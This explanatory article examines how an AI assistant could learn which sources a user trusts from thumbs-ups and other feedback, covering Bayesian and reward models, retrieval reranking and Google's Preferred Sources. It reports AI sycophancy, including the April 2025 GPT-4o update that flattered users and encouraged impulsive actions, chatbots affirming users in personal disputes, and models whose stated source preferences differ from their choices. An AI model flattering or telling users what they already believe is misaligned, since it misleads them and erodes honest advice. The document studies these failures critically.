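These results weaken the simple claim that an approval is a reward for flattery. If the magazine is right about old houses, Tom's thumbs-up for an answer that agrees with him is the rating a well-informed judge would have given. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn the wrong lesson from such data. If users are usually right, agreement and approval will usually occur together, and the model may go on agreeing when the user is wrong. A system that learns source weights could make the same mistake with publishers. Because Tom has good judgment about boilers, it could learn to favour publishers that agree with him about vaccines.

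The table's one large exception is mistaken claims about morals or relationships, where Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what the person had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot the researchers had set up to do one or the other.

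Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more and rated their likelihood of returning to it about 13% higher. But it left them 25 to 62% more convinced they were in the right and 10 to 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Many described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether an answer was balanced would not have exposed the problem.

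The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they studied different kinds of cases. Cheng and colleagues compared clear approval of the user's conduct with clear disapproval, without a neutral reply for comparison, on matters where people have a lot of pride at stake. Most pairs in the preference collections differed much less, and many concerned ordinary facts. Tom's question about his heating bill seems closer to these ordinary cases, though it would be more like Cheng's if he had already told his family that heat pumps were a waste of money.

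### The part that thumbs-ups played in the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, after giving approvals more influence over its training. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several such signals and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. OpenAI had found the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings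 probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

This episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-ups, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

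Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model with a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The results were good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the model. OpenAI had used approvals both to train the model and to test it, so any bias in them could get through both stages. A developer would run the same risk by learning Tom's source weights from his approvals and then judging the weights by whether he approved more often.

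OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the same update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That may help with personal advice, since people can come to regret flattery. It would help less with a congenial source, one whose reports agree with what the user already believes. Tom could stay satisfied for years with a publisher that was wrong about heat pumps if he never bought one.

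### Why a reasonable person rates a congenial source higher

Tom can prefer a publisher that agrees with him without being vain or closed-minded. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, start from the observation that someone who is unsure how good a source is and reasons correctly about probability will think better of it when its reports match what they expected. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

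Suppose Tom has never read the magazine before. He thinks there is a probability g that it is a good source, which reports correctly with probability a. Otherwise it is a poor source that might as well toss a coin. Before reading anything, he believes with probability h that a heat pump would raise his bill. A good source could report a rise in two ways, either because the bill would rise and it is right, or because the bill would fall and it is wrong. The probability r that a good source reports a rise is therefore

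r = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h).

A poor source reports a rise half the time. Once the magazine has reported a rise, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is good:

P(good, given the report) = g × r / (g × r + (1 − g) × 0.5).

This is higher than g when r is above 0.5. Rearranging the first formula gives r − 0.5 = (2a − 1) × (h − 0.5). So if a good source is right more than half the time, the report raises Tom's trust in the magazine exactly when he already thought a rise was more likely than not.

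If g is 0.5, a is 0.9 and h is 0.8, then r is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74, and Tom's probability that the magazine is good goes up from 50% to about 60%. If the magazine had reported a fall instead, his probability would have dropped to about 34%. Maria, who thinks a rise only 20% likely, would lower her probability that the magazine is good after reading the same page. Both are reasoning correctly, but all they have learned so far about what heat pumps do to bills in old houses comes from a source whose quality they don't know.

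Whether this makes Tom's approval useful depends on where his 80% came from. If he worked it out from his neighbours' bills, his approval gives the assistant some of that information. But if it came from one remark by a salesman, the same remark can count twice. Tom approves of the magazine because of the remark, the assistant gives the magazine more weight, and its next answer makes him more confident of what the salesman told him.

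Now suppose Tom installs the pump and his bill rises. A good source had a 90% chance of predicting this and a poor one had 50%, so the probability that the magazine is good becomes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or 64%. If the bill falls, the probability becomes 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or 17%. The calculation no longer includes Tom's original belief, and Maria would reach the same figures. An approval Tom gives after seeing the bill is therefore evidence about the magazine in a way that his approval on the day he read the answer was not.

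Gentzkow and Shapiro used this reasoning to explain biased news. If customers think better of outlets that confirm their expectations, an outlet that wants a reputation for quality has a reason to slant its reports towards those expectations, even though this can leave everyone worse off. Their model predicts less bias where customers get independent evidence of what is true. An assistant that gave a source more weight after each approval could create the same incentive for publishers. The assistant would also have this incentive, because users would judge it by whether its answers matched their expectations. Cheng's participants may have trusted the affirming chatbot more partly because they made this kind of inference, not only because they enjoyed hearing that they were right.

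Trust can also affect how people judge an argument. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of online comments on a five-point scale. All participants saw comments from the same collection, some with reasoning errors, but the authorship label varied by group. The flawed comments scored 2.40 on average with no label, 2.53 when labeled as written by AI, and 3.35 when labeled as written by a human. The sound comments got similar scores whatever the label.

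The labels in this experiment named a type of author, not a publisher, so the size of the effect might differ for a magazine. But if a publisher's name works in the same way, Tom will be most lenient towards the magazine when its reasoning is weak. His later approvals would partly reflect trust he already had, and a system that treated each one as an independent test would be overconfident about the magazine.

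### Better evidence of trust

An approval is better evidence about a source if the user has looked at what supports the answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers to the same question, having deliberately made one answer in each pair worse by using poor sources or leaving sources out. At first, participants picked the better answer as more trustworthy in only 84 of 300 comparisons, often favouring the other because it was clearer or offered more practical advice. After seeing a truthful note about each answer's sources, support or gaps, they picked the better one in 165. The improvement is large, but only 21 people took part, so the exact numbers may differ in a larger study.

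A system could apply this by giving little weight to a thumbs-up that arrives four seconds after a long answer, and more to one that follows a visit to the cited page. But by visiting the page, Tom checks only whether the magazine reported what the assistant attributed to it. An assistant that remembers the original question could ask him about his bill next winter to find out whether the magazine was right.

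Corrections can be more informative still, because they may name both the source and the fault. If Tom writes "that survey only covered houses without insulation", he shows which source he is judging and why, whereas a thumbs-down would leave the system to guess. But extracting such lessons automatically is difficult. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback in users' follow-up messages from two large collections of real conversations. Using what people had asked for, as well as whether they were pleased, improved a model's performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Some users also "correct" an assistant that was right, so a system should recheck the source before lowering its weight.

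Repeated visits are good evidence that Tom trusts the magazine if he chooses it himself, by typing in its address or asking the assistant what it has published about radiators. Counting visits he makes through links in the assistant's answers would treat the assistant's own past selections as proof of his trust. Deliberate visits can still mislead, since people also read publications that they enjoy but don't believe, or that they want to argue with. They are most useful as a reason to ask Tom whether he trusts the magazine on heating.

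His answer would resolve most of the ambiguity in his thumbs-ups. If he said, "Use the magazine for running costs, but not for subsidies," the assistant would know which source he trusts, on which topic, and where that trust ends, regardless of whether he likes short answers. But if he came to trust the magazine because it kept confirming what he expected, his answer would reflect the same bias, and the assistant would need the magazine's record of past predictions to detect it.

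## Turning approvals into source weights

The simplest way to turn Tom's approvals into source weights is to count them. For each source, the system records n, the number of answers that relied on it, and k, the number of those that Tom approved. Dividing k by n gives an approval rate, but it is unreliable when n is small. A blog that was used once, in an answer Tom approved, would score 100% and outrank a magazine with 45 approvals out of 50.

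The Beta-binomial model, a standard statistical tool for yes-or-no data, avoids this by starting every source with some imaginary ratings. If each source starts with u approvals and v non-approvals, its weight is

weight = (k + u) / (n + u + v).

Setting u and v to 1 gives a uniform prior, which treats every approval rate as equally likely before any ratings arrive. The blog's weight is then 2/3, or 0.67, and the magazine's is 46/52, or 0.88. With u and v at 10, the blog gets 0.52 and the magazine 0.79, and each new rating changes the weights less.

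The developer also has to decide whether accepting a source without complaint counts as approval. If it does, almost every source will end up with a weight near 1, and the ranking will depend on a handful of complaints.

### How the less accurate outlet wins

A count estimates how often Tom approves of a source's reports, which can differ greatly from how often they are accurate. Suppose the assistant answers each of his questions from one of two outlets. Outlet A is accurate 90% of the time, and half of its reports are congenial. Outlet C is accurate 60% of the time, but 90% of its reports are congenial. For both outlets, congenial reports are as likely to be accurate as the rest.

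Tom approves 90% of congenial reports, true or false, because he seldom checks good news. He approves 40% of uncongenial reports that are true and 10% of those that are false. His expected approval rates are

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.635

C: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.838.

After 50 answers from each outlet, Tom will have approved about 32 of A's and 42 of C's. With a uniform prior, A's weight is 33/52, or 0.635, and C's is 43/52, or 0.827. If the assistant then relied on C because of its higher weight, Tom would get accurate reports 60% of the time, compared with 75% if it chose an outlet at random and 90% if it always used A.

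Collecting more ratings makes this worse, because the count then measures Tom's approval more precisely, and he really does approve of C more often. After ten answers from each outlet, A would still come out ahead by luck about 9% of the time. After 50, the chance is below 1%.

One remedy is to mix approval with accuracy that the developer has measured separately, for example by checking each outlet's past claims against what happened. If λ is the share given to approval, then

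weight = λ × approval + (1 − λ) × accuracy.

With λ at 0.5, A gets 0.77 and C gets 0.71. A stays ahead if λ is below about 0.61. This limit is the accuracy gap divided by the sum of the accuracy and approval gaps, or 0.3/(0.3 + 0.192), so it falls when the outlets are closer in accuracy. If A were accurate only 70% of the time, λ would have to be below about 0.30. A developer therefore can't pick one safe value of λ for every pair of outlets. For restaurants λ could be 1, but for heating bills it should probably be close to 0 unless evidence shows that the user's approvals track accuracy.

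### Readers for whom learning helps

Some users' approvals depend on accuracy. Suppose Maria checks each report against her own bills before she rates it. She approves 80% of true reports and 20% of false ones, whether or not she likes what they say. Her expected approval rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, for A and 56% for C. After 50 answers from each, A's weight is 0.73 and C's is 0.56, so the assistant chooses the better outlet for Maria with the same counting rule that misled Tom. She gets accurate reports 90% of the time, compared with 75% if the assistant chose at random.

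Approvals can also identify the more accurate source for someone who never checks anything. A heating engineer might rate exactly as Tom does but already expect the right answer to 90% of yes-or-no questions. If neither outlet slants its reports towards its readers, A will agree with her 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 when both are right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 when both are wrong), and C only 58%. Because she is usually right, a source's agreement with her is a good sign of its accuracy. If she were misinformed and expected the right answer only 20% of the time, rating the same way would favour C.

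| Reader | Expected approval of A | Expected approval of C | Outlet with the higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, who likes good news and reads an outlet that slants towards him | 64% | 84% | C |
| Maria, who checks before rating | 74% | 56% | A |
| Engineer, who rates as Tom does but is usually right | 78% | 58% | A |
| Misinformed reader, who rates as Tom does and is usually wrong | 52% | 60% | C |

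The table also suggests how Tom's approvals would have to change for A to overtake C. Approving more unwelcome true reports would hardly help, because he would have to approve more than 92% of them, a higher rate than for welcome reports. But if he learned to spot false welcome reports and approved fewer than about 25% of them instead of 90%, A would lead even if he changed nothing else. To judge whether a user's approvals are safe to learn from, a developer could therefore test how often the user approves welcome reports that are false.

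### Separating the source from the rest of the answer

A regression can estimate how much each feature of an answer contributes to Tom's approval, so that the magazine doesn't get credit for being brief or for agreeing with him. The system adds up a total for each answer:

total = baseline + b₁ × (answer is short) + b₂ × (answer agrees with Tom) + source weight.

The chance that he approves is 1/(1 + e^(−total)). The system then looks for the values of b₁, b₂ and the source weights that make Tom's ratings most probable, with a penalty for large values. When there are few ratings, the penalty keeps every source weight near zero, which is neutral, so the assistant treats sources almost alike until there is good evidence to do otherwise.

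In the example with two outlets, holding agreement constant removes C's advantage. Tom approves 90% of congenial reports from either outlet. Among uncongenial reports, he approves 37% of A's and 28% of C's, because more of A's are true. A regression with enough data would therefore give A more weight, even though Tom's overall approval rate is 20 points higher for C.

But only one in ten of C's reports is uncongenial, so 50 answers from C contain about five that can reveal this difference. To detect it reliably, the system would need about 2,400 rated answers from each outlet, and few people will ever rate that many. The regression would probably leave A and C with nearly equal weights, which is better for Tom than preferring C but gives him little benefit from personalization.

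The regression also requires data on whether each answer agreed with Tom, so the system must keep a record of what he believes. That record may be harmless when the topic is heat pumps, but on abortion or immigration a developer would be collecting sensitive opinions to correct for them. This is a reason to limit the method to topics where a leak would do little harm.

### Scoring whole answers for one user

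A personalized reward model scores an entire answer and need not assign a weight to any source. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presented an influential early version. Its method infers a hidden vector from a few of a user's choices between answers. This vector is a short list of numbers that represents what is distinctive about that user's preferences. The reward model then scores each answer using both the text and the vector. Because the method infers a range of plausible vectors, it can also identify which question would reveal most about the user. Poddar and colleagues reported that it predicted preferences 10 to 25% better than existing methods on datasets of choices by users with conflicting tastes.

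Later methods made the role of the vector simpler. PReF, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, introduced, scores an answer as

score = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + w_J × f_J.

The f's are features of the answer, which are the same for all users, and the w's are the user's own weights on those features. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that the user prefers the first to the second.

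PReF learns the features from a table of who preferred which answer, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. It looks for a small set of features and personal weights that reproduce the table. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the system estimates only the w's, using the kind of penalized regression described above. It chooses each new pair of answers to reduce its uncertainty about the w's as much as possible. In one test, 15 pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random pairs.

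Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 responses from a user are enough to personalize answers, and that people preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. In the test with real people, however, 28 volunteers each made 30 choices, and the researchers used 15 to learn each person's weights and the other 15 to test them. With so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for the 67% figure runs from 57% to 77%.

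The features in that test came from simulated users with different style preferences, such as for long or short answers. When the researchers had a language model describe the learned features, it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". A model built on such features can still favour a source, even though none of them measures trust in it. Suppose Tom's weights are 0.8 for brevity and 0.4 for friendliness. A draft based on the magazine scores 1 on brevity and 0.5 on friendliness, which gives a total of 1.0. A draft based on the agency's longer report scores 0 and 0.5, which gives 0.2. The model predicts that Tom will choose the magazine's draft 69% of the time. An assistant that always showed him the higher-scoring draft would show him the magazine's every time.

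*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula but requires each user's weights to be zero or more and add up to 1, so each user is modelled as a blend of a few typical scoring patterns. This constraint makes a user's weights easier to learn from very little data, but it limits how the model can represent distrust. PReF could give Tom a negative weight on a feature for "relies on the energy agency", while LoRe could represent the same distrust only if one of its shared patterns already gave such answers low scores.

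### How much these models learn from real users

These methods look less impressive when real people provide only a little feedback. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them on PRISM, a collection of real people's choices between answers, using data from 1,287 users who averaged six conversations each. A model that ignored who the user was predicted 64.4% of choices correctly, Poddar's method 64.3% and LoRe 63.0%. The paper's own method, which learns starting weights that adapt quickly to a new user, reached 65.3%. On a second collection, with 50 or 100 choices per person for learning, the paper's method reached 69.6%, against 67.8% for the model that ignored the user.

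Simulated users may explain part of the difference from earlier results. Shenfeld and colleagues also used PRISM, but they needed many opinions on the same pairs of answers, so they had language models play the users and add ratings. PReF's answers beat non-personalized ones 80% of the time after 10 responses, while answers based on participants' own written instructions won only 62% of the time. Learned preferences seem to work better than declared ones here, but the simulated users probably had more consistent tastes than Tom does.

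In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found a more basic failure in Poddar's method. With complex data, the reward model can learn to ignore the hidden vector and give everyone the same scores. They showed this by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. When the method failed, it inferred nearly the same vector for both users. Kim and Kim fixed this by training the system to produce opposite vectors for opposite users. A developer could run the same check on source weights by reversing Tom's ratings and seeing whether the weights change.

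General reward models have trouble with individual tastes too. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good answers, only one of which meets a particular person's stated needs. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer at most 75.94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did this without seeing the person's profile, probably because some personal needs are things that most people want. Models the researchers trained specifically for personalization scored only 49 to 68%, but the data had just one question per person, which gave those models little to learn from.

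*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory in which a personal model should help more when users disagree more, as in Gârbacea's example of direct answers and careful caveats. If all users want the same thing, distinguishing between them brings no gain and may require more data to reach the same accuracy.

This supports treating accuracy and taste separately, since everyone needs accurate figures. The system can pool evidence about the magazine's accuracy from thousands of users, or from those with similar houses, and use Tom's own ratings to learn how long he likes his answers to be.

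### Adding a trust term to retrieval scores

Search systems usually rank documents by relevance, or how closely they match the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply relevance by a weight for the type of source. They set the weights by hand, giving 0.95 to peer-reviewed research, 0.90 to government, 0.50 to blogs and 0.30 to AI-written text. In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two questions.

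The method can also update the weights after each question. A good result adds 0.015 to the weight of its source type, and a misleading one subtracts 0.025. The experiment used the correct labels to determine which results were good. Using Tom's approvals instead would greatly exaggerate his preference for outlet C. Suppose outlets A and C both start at 0.50, with each approval counting as a good result and each non-approval as a misleading one. A's 32 approvals and 18 non-approvals would raise its weight to 0.53, while C's 42 and 8 would raise its weight to 0.93.

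A low starting weight can also become permanent. In the experiment, blogs never reached the top five, so the system received no feedback on them and their weight never changed. A new outlet that started with a low weight for Tom could get stuck in the same way, however good its reports were.

TrustPropRAG, which Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed, spreads feedback from rated documents to unrated ones. Li and Chen suggest using software that traces an answer back to the documents that contributed to it, so that a thumbs-up doesn't credit every link. The system then connects documents that share a source or support each other, and also connects documents that contradict each other. It gives each document a trust score t between 0 and 1, chosen to make the sum of three kinds of terms as small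 as possible:

- (t₁ − t₂)² for each pair that shares a source or agrees
- (t₁ + t₂ − 1)² for each pair that conflicts
- (t − y)² for each rated document, where y is close to 1 if users marked it reliable and close to 0 if they marked it unreliable

The system also gives more influence to connections it is more confident about. Suppose Tom approves an answer based on the magazine's survey, so y is about 1 for the survey. The magazine has also published an article on radiators, and the agency's trial contradicts the survey. All the terms are zero when the survey and the article both have a trust score of 1 and the trial has a score of 0, so Tom's single thumbs-up raises the score of an article he never read and eliminates trust in the agency's trial.

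To rank the documents, the system calculates

score = α × trust + (1 − α) × relevance,

with α set to 0.6 in most of the experiments. If the trial's relevance is 0.9 and the survey's is only 0.5, the trial scores 0.36 and the survey 0.80. The α in this formula balances trust against relevance, whereas λ in the example with two outlets balances approval against accuracy. A developer who used both would have to set them separately, and a low α would not correct a trust score that came from the wrong evidence.

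Li and Chen tested the system on three collections of factual questions, adding fabricated documents that contradicted the correct answer for half of the questions. With simulated feedback on 30% of the documents, factual documents made up 77 to 96% of the top five, compared with 38 to 57% without the system. The share of correct answers was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. Much of the improvement came from spreading the feedback to unrated documents. On two of the collections, 36% of answers were correct when feedback was used only on the rated documents, and 49% were correct when it was spread.

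The system still helped when 40% of the feedback labels were wrong, but those errors did not favour any particular conclusion, so correct labels on neighbouring documents could offset them. The errors in Tom's approvals would mostly favour reports that heat pumps are a bad idea. Such reports tend to support one another, so the system would spread his mistake to more documents instead of correcting it.

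The test was also easier than the open web because, for two of the three collections, the researchers invented the sources and gave each one either only factual or only fabricated documents. A real magazine can be right about radiators and wrong about subsidies. All users shared the same trust scores. TrustPropRAG is therefore good evidence that a search system can use reliable labels, but it doesn't show that one person's approvals are reliable enough to supply them.

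### The personalization tax

Personalization can also damage abilities unrelated to the user's tastes. Dong, Hu and colleagues call this the personalization tax in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025). They took a reward model that could already recognize safe and well-reasoned answers and trained separate copies on individual users' choices. The copies became better at predicting what their users liked, but their scores on standard tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%.

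The tax appeared with two synthetic datasets in which users disagreed strongly. In one of them, the majority's choice matched a particular user's choice only 33% of the time. The tax did not appear with a dataset of real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, where the majority matched each person 81 to 87% of the time. Personalization could help less there, and training on one person's choices changed the model less. The result therefore applies most clearly to users with unusual preferences, who also have the most to gain from personalization. Dong and colleagues found that a separate model for each user protected minority preferences that a shared model missed.

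Counting approvals or fitting a regression may still make an assistant less accurate, even though the language model is unchanged, because the assistant has to read what the system has learned. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with and without a memory profile. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on questions of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge whose answers did not depend on the user.

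The effect on advice was much larger. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options that would have been useful to the user when it had no profile, but only 34% when it had one. Asking a model to first consider whether the personal information was necessary helped only slightly. When GPT-5.4-mini had both a profile and past conversations, this instruction raised its share from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% when it had neither.

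The form of the memory may also matter. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that even harmless memories made assistants more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that the effect was smallest when the system stored abstract summaries instead of detailed episodes. This modestly supports storing a number for each source instead of the conversations that produced it.

In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that a user's history can pull factual answers towards what the user has said before. In a simulation, small language models played people learning facts from larger ones. Learners whose teacher had access to their history were 10.5% less accurate on average than those whose teacher did not. The histories in this study and the profiles in Wang's described people and their past conversations, not the publishers they trusted, so a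 note about the magazine might have a smaller or larger effect on Tom's answers.

Sun and colleagues also built a partial remedy. A small classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the user's history is distorting a factual answer. If the risk is high, the system removes the effect of the history. If the history seems useful, as it would be for a question about the user's own plans, the system keeps or strengthens that effect. The method improved combined scores on factual and personal questions by more than 50% on average. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside developers often lack, but a simpler system could instead classify the question before using any source weights. Tom's learned weights could then have their full effect when he asks for a restaurant and almost none when he asks what a heat pump would cost to run.

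## Choosing where source weights act in an answer

After the system gives the installers' magazine a weight of 0.8 and the energy agency 0.2, the developer must decide which of the assistant's steps use those weights. Depending on that choice, Tom could get a complete answer with a small badge beside one link, or an answer that leaves out the agency's trial.

| Where the weight acts | What Tom gains | What he can lose | What he can see |
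|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | Pages from publishers he trusts that a general search would miss | Pages that a neutral query would have found | Only the searches that the assistant displays |
| Retrieving | Freedom from sites he considers worthless | Every report from an excluded publisher | Nothing, unless the assistant lists what it excluded |
| Ranking | Trusted pages among the first that the assistant reads | Pages that drop below the cut-off | The pages that the answer links to, but not the ones that dropped out |
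| Settling conflicts | One estimate that reflects what he knows about the publishers | Accuracy, if his trust is misplaced | The weighting, if the answer states it and gives both figures |
| Wording | Fewer caveats about publishers he has good reason to trust | A fair description of the other report | The words, but not the ones Maria reads |
| Labelling links | A quick way to spot publishers he trusts | Some of the attention he would have given to other links | The label itself |

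A later step can't restore what an earlier one removed, so if the agency's trial never reaches the language model, careful wording can't help Tom. Ranking can exclude a page just as filtering does, even though it changes only the order, because an assistant reads a limited number of pages. If it finds 20 pages and reads the first five, it will still read the trial if ranking moves it from third place to fourth, but not if ranking moves it to sixth. A developer could prevent this by reserving one of the five places for the most relevant page from a publisher that Tom's weights don't favour.

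If Tom's weights only label links, the assistant answers his question about his heating bill by reading both reports and treating them alike. It tells him what each one found and gives the midpoint, a saving of 50 euros a year. A badge marks the magazine's link. Tom may ignore the link to the trial, but he has still read what the trial found.

Suppose the weights act as a retrieval filter that admits only publishers with a weight above 0.5. The assistant reads only the survey and tells Tom that his bill would rise by 200 euros. Using his weights to settle the conflict would have given a loss of only 100 euros, but the filter reduced the agency's weight from 0.2 to zero. The answer will probably also sound more confident, because nothing the model read contradicted the survey. A filter is easier to justify when it excludes a site that publishes invented test results.

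### Google's Preferred Sources

The main working example of declared trust is Google's Preferred Sources, which launched in the United States and India on 12 August 2025. Osborn (2025), in *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search*, explained that the sites people chose would appear more often in Top Stories, the panel of news articles in Google's search results, or in a separate section. People would still see other sites. More than half of the early testers had chosen four or more preferred sources.

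By December 2025, people had chosen nearly 90,000 different sites, according to Google's *Preferred Sources in Top Stories is now available in English* (2025). The total had passed 345,000 by 27 May 2026, when Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announced that the feature was coming to AI Overviews (AI-written summaries above some search results) and AI Mode (conversational search). By August it was more than 600,000, according to Loew's *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (2026). Each site counts once, however many people choose it, so these totals show how varied the choices are but not how many people use the feature.

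Whether a user's choice of source affects ranking or only adds a label has varied across Google Search and over time. In Top Stories, it has affected ranking since the launch. For AI answers, Google at first promised only, in its documentation for website owners, that a chosen site "can be highlighted" with a badge. Li reported in May, in *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources*, that the badge appeared when a chosen site happened to be in the answer, and that Google was working on using people's choices as a ranking signal there too.

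On 1 December 2026 Google announced that it was merging Preferred Sources with the option to follow publishers in Discover, its personalized feed, under the name Favorites. Preferred Sources at first only labeled chosen sites in AI answers. According to the Favorites documentation, a chosen site still carries a badge but is now also "more likely to appear as a supporting link" in AI Mode and AI Overviews.

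Google doesn't explain whether a favourite site can also change the text of an answer. Google might write the answer first and then choose which of several suitable pages to link to, which would not change the evidence behind the answer. Or it might give the model more pages from favourite sites before it writes, so Tom's list would affect what he reads even if he never opened a link. In Top Stories, a user's preference does not bypass Google's quality systems, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Quality Signals And Preferred Sources*, which gives some protection against bad choices.

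The merger also shows how a choice made for one purpose can take effect somewhere else. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover* that existing preferences carry over automatically. Someone who followed a site in Discover because its stories were entertaining may now see more links to it under factual answers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also described treating the sites a user subscribes to as preferred sources, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search*. That would be closer to learned trust, because Google would be inferring trust from subscriptions, which people also buy for other reasons, such as the crossword.

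Tom would find the tool fairly imprecise because he can choose a whole site or subdomain but not one section of it, and he can't limit his choice to a topic such as running costs. According to Google's help page, sources that aren't updated regularly may be unavailable, which could exclude an agency that publishes one careful trial every few years.

Publishers also compete for a place on these lists. Since August 2026 they have been able to put a button on their pages that adds their site in one click. Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, found that The Telegraph, The Guardian and the Daily Mail had adopted it. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, argues that the button favours publishers with loyal audiences and offers little to new and small ones. Tom's list could therefore depend partly on which publishers asked him to add them.

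### What the click figure can show

Google often says that people click twice as much on preferred sources, but it has described the comparison in different ways. In December 2025 it compared clicks on a site before and after a person chose it, and Google's *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026) did the same. In its May 2026 announcement, Google said only that people are "twice as likely to click through to a Preferred Source". PPC Land took this to mean that labelled links get twice as many clicks as unlabelled ones. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google hadn't explained how it measured the figure or whether it had accounted for users' intent.

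Comparing clicks before and after the choice can't isolate the effect of the label, because choosing a site also makes it appear more often. Suppose the magazine appears in 10 of every 100 searches Tom makes, and he opens it one time in five, for a total of two clicks. If it appears in 20 of every 100 searches after he chooses it, and he still opens it one time in five, he clicks four times. His clicks have doubled even though the label had no effect on him. Some of the increase might also have happened without the feature, since people may choose a site just when they are becoming more interested in it.

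Comparing preferred sites with other sites would be even less informative. Tom chose the magazine because he likes it, and he may already have opened its links twice as often as other links. Google could measure the badge's effect by hiding it from a random half of the people who have chosen a site, while keeping the ranking the same for everyone. Its announcements describe no such experiment. Even if the badge did double Tom's clicks, that would show only that he reads the magazine more, possibly in place of something better.

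### Models have source preferences of their own

An assistant without personal weights can still favour some sources over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models from six companies for "latent source preferences", or tendencies to favour information because of the name attached to it. In the key experiments, a model compared two items with the same meaning but different sources. For example, it might have to pick which of two versions of a news story, each from a different outlet, had higher journalistic standards. The researchers controlled for the order of the items, so a model that judged only the text should have shown no consistent preference for either outlet.

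Several models, especially the larger ones, had strong preferences, and these models tended to rank sources similarly. Preferences also depended on the topic. When recommending readings for a seminar, the models chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons if it was about health, but only 19% if it was about computer vision. In a similar test with online shops, they chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

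Much of this is sensible. A person who can't check a medical paper would also give some credit to a leading medical journal, and a source's reputation matters when the question is about journalistic standards. But other preferences are hard to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given its name, but only 53% when given its handle on the social network X. Some models favoured news sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer.

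A developer can't discover these preferences just by asking the model, because Khan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences often differed from their choices. The preferences are also hard to switch off. When models chose among real articles from AllSides, a site that collects left, centre and right-leaning coverage of the same events, the outlet's name largely determined the choice, and instructions to disregard the source mostly didn't work. The tests used fairly small models and forced them to choose between items, so the effects may differ when a current assistant writes an answer from ten web pages.

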